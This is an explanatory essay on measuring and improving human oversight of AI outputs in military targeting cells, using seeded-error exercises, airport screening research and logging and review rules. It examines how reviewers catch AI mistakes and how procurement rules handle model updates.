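In an illustrative exercise, a targeting cell reviews 300 AI outputs in four hours. Fifteen of them are seeded errors, and the cell doesn't know how many there are. The controllers who run the exercise also arrange some awkward moments:

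- The model labels a dairy as a fuel depot with a confidence score of 0.97. Another map layer shows the depot too, but only because it copies the model's label.
- The link to headquarters fails for 40 minutes, just as a damage estimate exceeds the duty commander's limit.
- The map goes on showing a launcher where a sensor last saw it half an hour earlier.

An analyst who counts the copied layer as confirmation has made the mistake that the rule on independent evidence is meant to prevent. A duty commander who approves the strike while the link is down may not know that the default is to hold fire, or may know it and think it foolish. Controllers should ask which, because training can fix ignorance of the rule, but if the commander disagrees with it, the rule itself may be bad.

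| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Seeded errors rejected, as a share of all seeded errors | Staff catch false detections but not omissions |
| Correct outputs wrongly rejected | Correct outputs rejected, as a share of all correct outputs | The share rises after a well-publicised mistake |
| Time taken | Minutes from opening the evidence to deciding, including the slowest tenth | Checks get shorter as the queue grows |
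| Referrals made | Cases referred, as a share of cases that met a trigger | Referrals stop when a senior officer is in a hurry |

A crew could catch every error by rejecting everything or by spending an hour on each output, so no single measure is enough. Fifteen errors are also too few to judge a crew. If it catches 12, the observed rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 96 percent. Combining results from several exercises gives a better estimate.

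The same exercise can test a rule if the controllers randomly assign half the crews to work without it. Suppose 40 seeded errors get past the analysts, and an officer who must countersign stops only one. The unit then has evidence for dropping the countersignature or changing what the officer sees. Officers who want fewer rules should welcome such exercises, which can reveal useless rules as well as violations.

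### Why override rates mislead

Headquarters usually has figures on how often staff approve or override the AI, because the software records every click. These figures don't show whether the staff were right, so they aren't enough to measure oversight. In this example with invented numbers, two teams override the AI equally often.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
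| Wrong outputs among them | 50 | 50 |
| Outputs overridden | 60 (6%) | 60 (6%) |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 45 | 10 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 15 | 50 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 5 | 40 |

Team B lets through eight times as many mistakes and also rejects more good outputs. A minimum override rate wouldn't help, since Team B could meet it by rejecting outputs at random. The override rate also depends on how often the model is wrong. If only 1 percent of outputs are wrong, a perfect team overrides 1 percent of them and looks as if it is approving everything without reading it.

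Some government guidance makes the mistake of treating frequent agreement with an algorithm as a failure of human oversight. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found guidance documents warning that a decision should count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Green also cites several experiments in which people's overrides tended to make decisions worse.

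A unit can estimate the missing rows of the table from live work. For Team B, an inspector with newer evidence could recheck all 60 overridden outputs and a random quarter of the 940 approved ones. If ten overrides were justified and ten of the 235 approved outputs were wrong, the team probably approved about 40 wrong outputs in all. It would then have caught about 20 percent of the errors. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 12 and 34 percent, which is precise enough to show a serious problem.

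### Why people miss rare errors

People find it harder to spot something they seldom see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. When the researchers cut the share of trials with a target from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent.

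*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects doesn't reliably change. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect in the literature may be somewhat too high, but the direction is consistent.

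As an AI model improves and its mistakes become rarer, analysts checking its outputs may catch a smaller share of them. A better model can still be worth having, because fewer mistakes may go undetected in total. At the miss rates in the early experiment, analysts checking 1,000 outputs would miss 35 errors if half the outputs were wrong, and three if ten were wrong. But it isn't safe to assume that a crew that did well in an exercise full of errors will do equally well when errors are rare.

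*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that one group of researchers tried to help people find rare targets, including slowing people down and adding a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but they also led to more false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried a gentler version by adding extra targets throughout the task. In one of their experiments, 81 people looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Real targets were rare, and four-fifths of the added targets were the same letter. People found that letter 78.9 percent of the time with the added targets and 70.5 percent without them. For the other letter, the rates were 69.9 and 66.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.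 False alarms stayed below 2 percent.

Eye tracking in a related experiment suggested that the benefit was so narrow because people looked more at items that resembled the target they had often seen. A unit that seeds only lorries mislabelled as launchers may therefore train its analysts to find lorries without making them any better at noticing a school on a list of military buildings.

Supervisors should probably tell analysts at once about a seeded error, but not congratulate them on every routine approval. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect when people learned after every trial whether they were right, whereas Becker and colleagues recommend feedback on the added targets. The difference is probably that constant feedback keeps confirming that there was nothing to find, while feedback only on added targets makes targets seem common.

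Seeding test cases isn't always the best use of the time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Evidence on whether a second reader helps is mixed, and a military unit would have to compare the two methods on its own images.

### What airports learned from false threats

Airport security has used seeded errors in live work for years. A system called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener immediately afterwards that the threat was false. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports that had adopted the system. At many European airports, a screener who finds too few of the false threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

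The false threats have to look real, but often they don't. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 images from one airport. About 34 percent had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 percent for loose items in a tray and 8 percent for bags. Screeners at that airport found 88 percent of the false threats, but they may have found some of them by recognising that the images were fake.

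*Aviation Security*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that nearly 14 percent of American airports submitted no test results for fiscal 2013. At some airports, officials switched the tests off for an extended period because the software was incompatible with new X-ray machines. Transportation Security Administration (TSA) headquarters used the results to update its library of images, but did not look for national trends. GAO later noted that the TSA issued new procedures for collecting the data in October 2016.

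The same audit describes covert tests, run by local officials, in which people carried forbidden items through checkpoints. When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than the local results had suggested. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and several airports had struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. A military inspector should therefore bring the planted errors and the controllers from outside the unit. The inspector should also check that the tests still run after every software upgrade.

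### Before anyone seeds errors into live military work

An airport screener who mistakes a fake gun for a real one delays one bag, but a fake launcher on a shared military map could divert a drone, be added to an ally's target list or be passed to a firing unit. Simulated data in a live computer has already caused one false alarm in the American missile warning system.

Live seeding could be reasonably safe if a system met all of these conditions:

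1. The software marks each seeded error in a way the reviewers can't see, and blocks marked items from reaching a weapon, a sensor, another headquarters or an ally.
2. A safety officer outside the shift can see every seeded error and withdraw it immediately.
3. The screen reveals the test as soon as the reviewer decides. A seeded error that nobody opens disappears after ten minutes.
4. The software then removes it from the map, the target counts and the data that developers use to improve the model.
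5. Seeding stops when the queue passes a set length or when friendly forces are under attack.

Seeded omissions need more care, because hiding a real launcher from analysts could get someone killed. The safety officer can remove the yellow box from an old image of a launcher that someone has already dealt with.

Seeded errors would still carry two risks. Staff may dismiss a real threat as another test, so the rule should require them to treat every item as real. An enemy who got into the system could also put the hidden mark on real detections, causing the software to block them. Until a system has passed tests for both risks, seeded errors should be used only in exercises and in replays of old shifts on a separate network. Rechecking a sample of live approvals carries neither risk.

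### What to log

A log should let someone who wasn't on the shift work out what the reviewer knew and did. The entry below is for the lorry with the drilling mast, and its details are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Output | Detection 17, "rocket launcher", 02:10 |
| Provenance | Own satellite, image taken at 01:52, model version 4.2 |
| Evidence opened | Original image and a radar image from 02:05; seven minutes |
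| Reviewer's own view before seeing the label | Lorry with a mast |
| Decision and reason | Rejected; pipes stacked beside the mast |
| Person and authority | Duty analyst; certificate valid for version 4 until 1 March |
| Referrals and objections | Sent to the imagery specialist, who agreed after nine minutes |
| What it turned out to be | Drilling lorry; drone video at 06:30 |

For an attack, the entry also needs the collateral damage estimate, the legal advice and the approver's name. Nobody can count errors without the last row, but it is the row units are most likely to leave blank, because the shift has gone home by the time anyone knows the answer.

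Software can fill in most of the fields. If the reviewer spends 20 seconds typing the rest, 1,000 outputs take about five and a half hours of staff time. A unit may therefore want full entries only for outputs that could contribute to an attack or a main intelligence judgment. Staff should be able to add a correction but not erase the original entry.

The model version can be hard to record. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) found that the Pentagon's standard process for acquiring software doesn't clearly require a record linking each release to its data, model, software and settings. Without that record, investigators may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a software flaw, poisoned training data or a tampered model.

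### When to review a decision afterwards

A written trigger stops a commander from choosing which decisions to examine. The unit should open a review when any of these things happens:

- Anyone, including a journalist or an aid group, credibly reports harm to civilians.
- The object turns out to be something other than what the AI said it was.
- Someone approved the output over a recorded objection.
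- The reviewer decided faster than anyone could have opened the evidence.
- The default applied because nobody answered a referral.

The unit should also review a random sample of decisions that met none of the triggers, perhaps one in 50. Otherwise it will learn only from bad outcomes and overlook people who skipped every check and were lucky.

Investigators should save the model, its settings and the images within a day, because the supplier may replace the model before the review ends. They should also ask who set the pace and chose the display before they ask why the analyst clicked "accept".

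### Incidents and near misses

Other units that use the same model also need to hear about any fault a review finds, preferably before it harms anyone. A near miss is a mistake that somebody caught after it had passed at least one check, or that was harmless only by luck. If an imagery specialist rejects the drilling lorry after an analyst has accepted it, the unit learns as much about the model as it would from a strike on the lorry.

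Both chambers of Congress proposed a reporting system for the 2027 defence bill. The Senate committee's version included a "centralized incident reporting repository" (Breaking Defense, 2026), which would track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to Liang. The House proposal, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, covers both incidents and vulnerabilities, and requires the Pentagon to count, analyse and fix them. It is unclear whether either provision survived the negotiations between the chambers.

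The two ideas would work well together. A repository that only stores reports can end up like the airport test data, which headquarters collected but didn't analyse for national trends. Each report needs an owner, a deadline for an answer and a way to warn other users of the same version. Some entries will have to stay classified, but a short warning such as "version 4 confuses drilling masts with launchers in snow" can usually be shared more widely than the full file.

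Commanders shouldn't treat a rise in reports as a rise in errors, because a unit that reports 30 near misses may be more careful than one that reports none. Units will stop reporting near misses if promotion boards see the count.

CSET proposes that each military unit have a responsible AI officer to document system flaws and user mistakes, report incidents to a higher authority and pass on new information. The role is modeled on the safety officer, who already handles accident reports. CSET also wants units to renew a certification regularly and share their performance figures with data scientists and testers.

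The job risks going to a busy captain who already has several extra duties. The officer needs protected hours, access to the logs and a way to send reports without the commander's consent. Like any AI specialist, the officer should have authority over the system but not over individual targets.

### After a model update

An update to an AI system can immediately make a user's qualification out of date, depending on what changed. The rule should state in advance which changes have this effect, so that the decision doesn't depend on whether the supplier calls the update "minor".

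| Change | Qualification | Legal review | System tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours or menus, same information | Short briefing | No change | Check that the functions still work |
| Lower score needed for a detection to appear | Practice with the extra false alarms | No change, unless reviewers relied on the old level | Measure misses and false alarms again |
| Same model retrained on new images | Short seeded-error test on the affected objects | Check the reviewers' assumptions | Repeat the standard tests and compare versions |
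| Different model behind the same screen | Suspend for targeting until holders pass again | Check the reviewers' assumptions | Full tests |
| New region, season or type of target | Suspend for that task | Reopen if the approved use didn't cover it | Test in those conditions |
| Software can now start an action itself | Suspend for that function | Reopen | Full tests, including how to stop it |

The January 2026 American AI strategy, however, aims to have the newest frontier models in use within 30 days of their public release. A realistic version of the test in which an analyst must catch 59 seeded errors takes almost 20 hours. If a new model arrived every month, retesting everyone in a cell would take almost an eighth of its working time, assuming each person works 160 hours a month.

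Skipping the retest can waste the benefit of a better model. Suppose the old model gets 50 of every 1,000 outputs wrong and analysts catch 40 of those. The new model gets only 30 wrong, but its mistakes look different and analysts catch 15. Undetected errors rise from 10 to 15. Once analysts have learned to recognise the new mistakes and again catch 80 percent, undetected errors fall to 6.

The example also supports updating. A unit that keeps the old model for a year to avoid retesting accepts four more errors per 1,000 outputs than it needs to. The best compromise is to apply the 30 days only to low-consequence work. Staff could use the new model for logistics and routine reports within the month, while the targeting cell runs it beside the old one and records where their outputs differ. Those differences would provide realistic questions for a shorter test. The cell would switch once enough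 analysts had passed, and might skip some releases.

The unit also needs the right to keep the old version running and to return to it. According to Lugo and Davis, government-wide guidance from 2025 supports contract terms on updates, a return to earlier versions and performance standards for new versions. They found no clear trigger in the Pentagon's core rules for retraining or reauthorising a model. They warn that program offices may treat a major model change as an ordinary software update. The House bill would require a framework for rapid deployment and policies on rapid revalidation. Revalidation should cover the people who use the model as well as the model itself.

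### The missing oversight document

Lugo and Davis tested the Pentagon's software process, the Software Acquisition Pathway, by following an imaginary program through the planning documents that the pathway requires. The program's system combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They did the same for a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

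The rules supported testing well, provided that the program office also found and used separate guidance on AI. They gave only partial support on data, traceability, updates and human oversight. They don't require a document setting out how people will supervise the system, or a fixed checkpoint to confirm that people can override it before the program moves from planning to development. The Pentagon has principles on responsible AI, but whether they shape a program depends on the people running it. The flight planner raised no comparable problem, because a person can check its routes against known fuel, weight and weather.

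One person did all the coding, the scenario was fictional, and the policies were those available in November 2025. The study examined what the rules require, so it doesn't show that real programs lack oversight plans, which a good program office may write without being required to.

A unit that receives a new system should ask for that plan. The plan should state what the system is for, where it performs badly, what the operator will see, how long a proper check takes and how to stop the system. If nobody can supply the plan, the unit will have found an important gap before relying on the system's first recommendation. The Pentagon could add the document to the pathway fairly cheaply, but officials would then have to keep it from becoming another form that contractors fill in with general promises.

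### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can themselves do harm. The 41 policies Green surveyed covered government algorithms in general, such as those that advise judges or welfare offices. The policies assume that people can reliably oversee an algorithm, but Green found that most research contradicts this. Requiring oversight then gives officials a "false sense of security" about a flawed system and shifts the blame to the person operating it.

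Green describes a case in Detroit where police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software falsely matched him. The suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief also admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators had done poor work, but they had not chosen to buy the software.

Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a computer's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, but upheld one man's sentence because it would have been the same without the estimate. Green points out that such a tool has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any decision, and that a judge's discretion is not enough of a safeguard if it does.

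Green opposes letting the algorithm decide alone and would instead require an agency to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that experiments support the planned form of oversight. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use. For targeting software, full public review is unrealistic, but a congressional committee with the right clearances could do part of the review.

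Later evidence is mixed. In the 2026 analysis of low-prevalence experiments, expertise gave no clear protection, which supports Green's pessimism. But scattering extra targets through a task did improve detection, and West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as a comparison group. People's ability to catch errors seems to vary with the task and the person, so a general verdict that oversight works or fails isn't much use to someone drafting rules.

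Defenders of oversight have responded by stating when it can work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. An exhausted analyst may lack only self-control. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they include compliance officers in it. They accept that humans may sometimes be unable to provide oversight.

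These replies weaken the claim that oversight can't work, but they don't answer Green's objection about legitimacy. Even perfect reviewers wouldn't make it right to use a system for an unlawful purpose, and their success could make the system harder to oppose. Whoever decides to adopt the system should decide whether its use is legitimate before anyone writes rules for its users.

A drafter can accept Green's burden of proof on the narrower question of errors. The rule could keep each AI function switched off for targeting until an outside team has tested the unit's own staff with planted errors and shown that they catch enough of the function's mistakes in the time they will have in practice. An inspector can verify compliance, and a legislator can ask how many functions failed the test and treat a report of no failures with suspicion.
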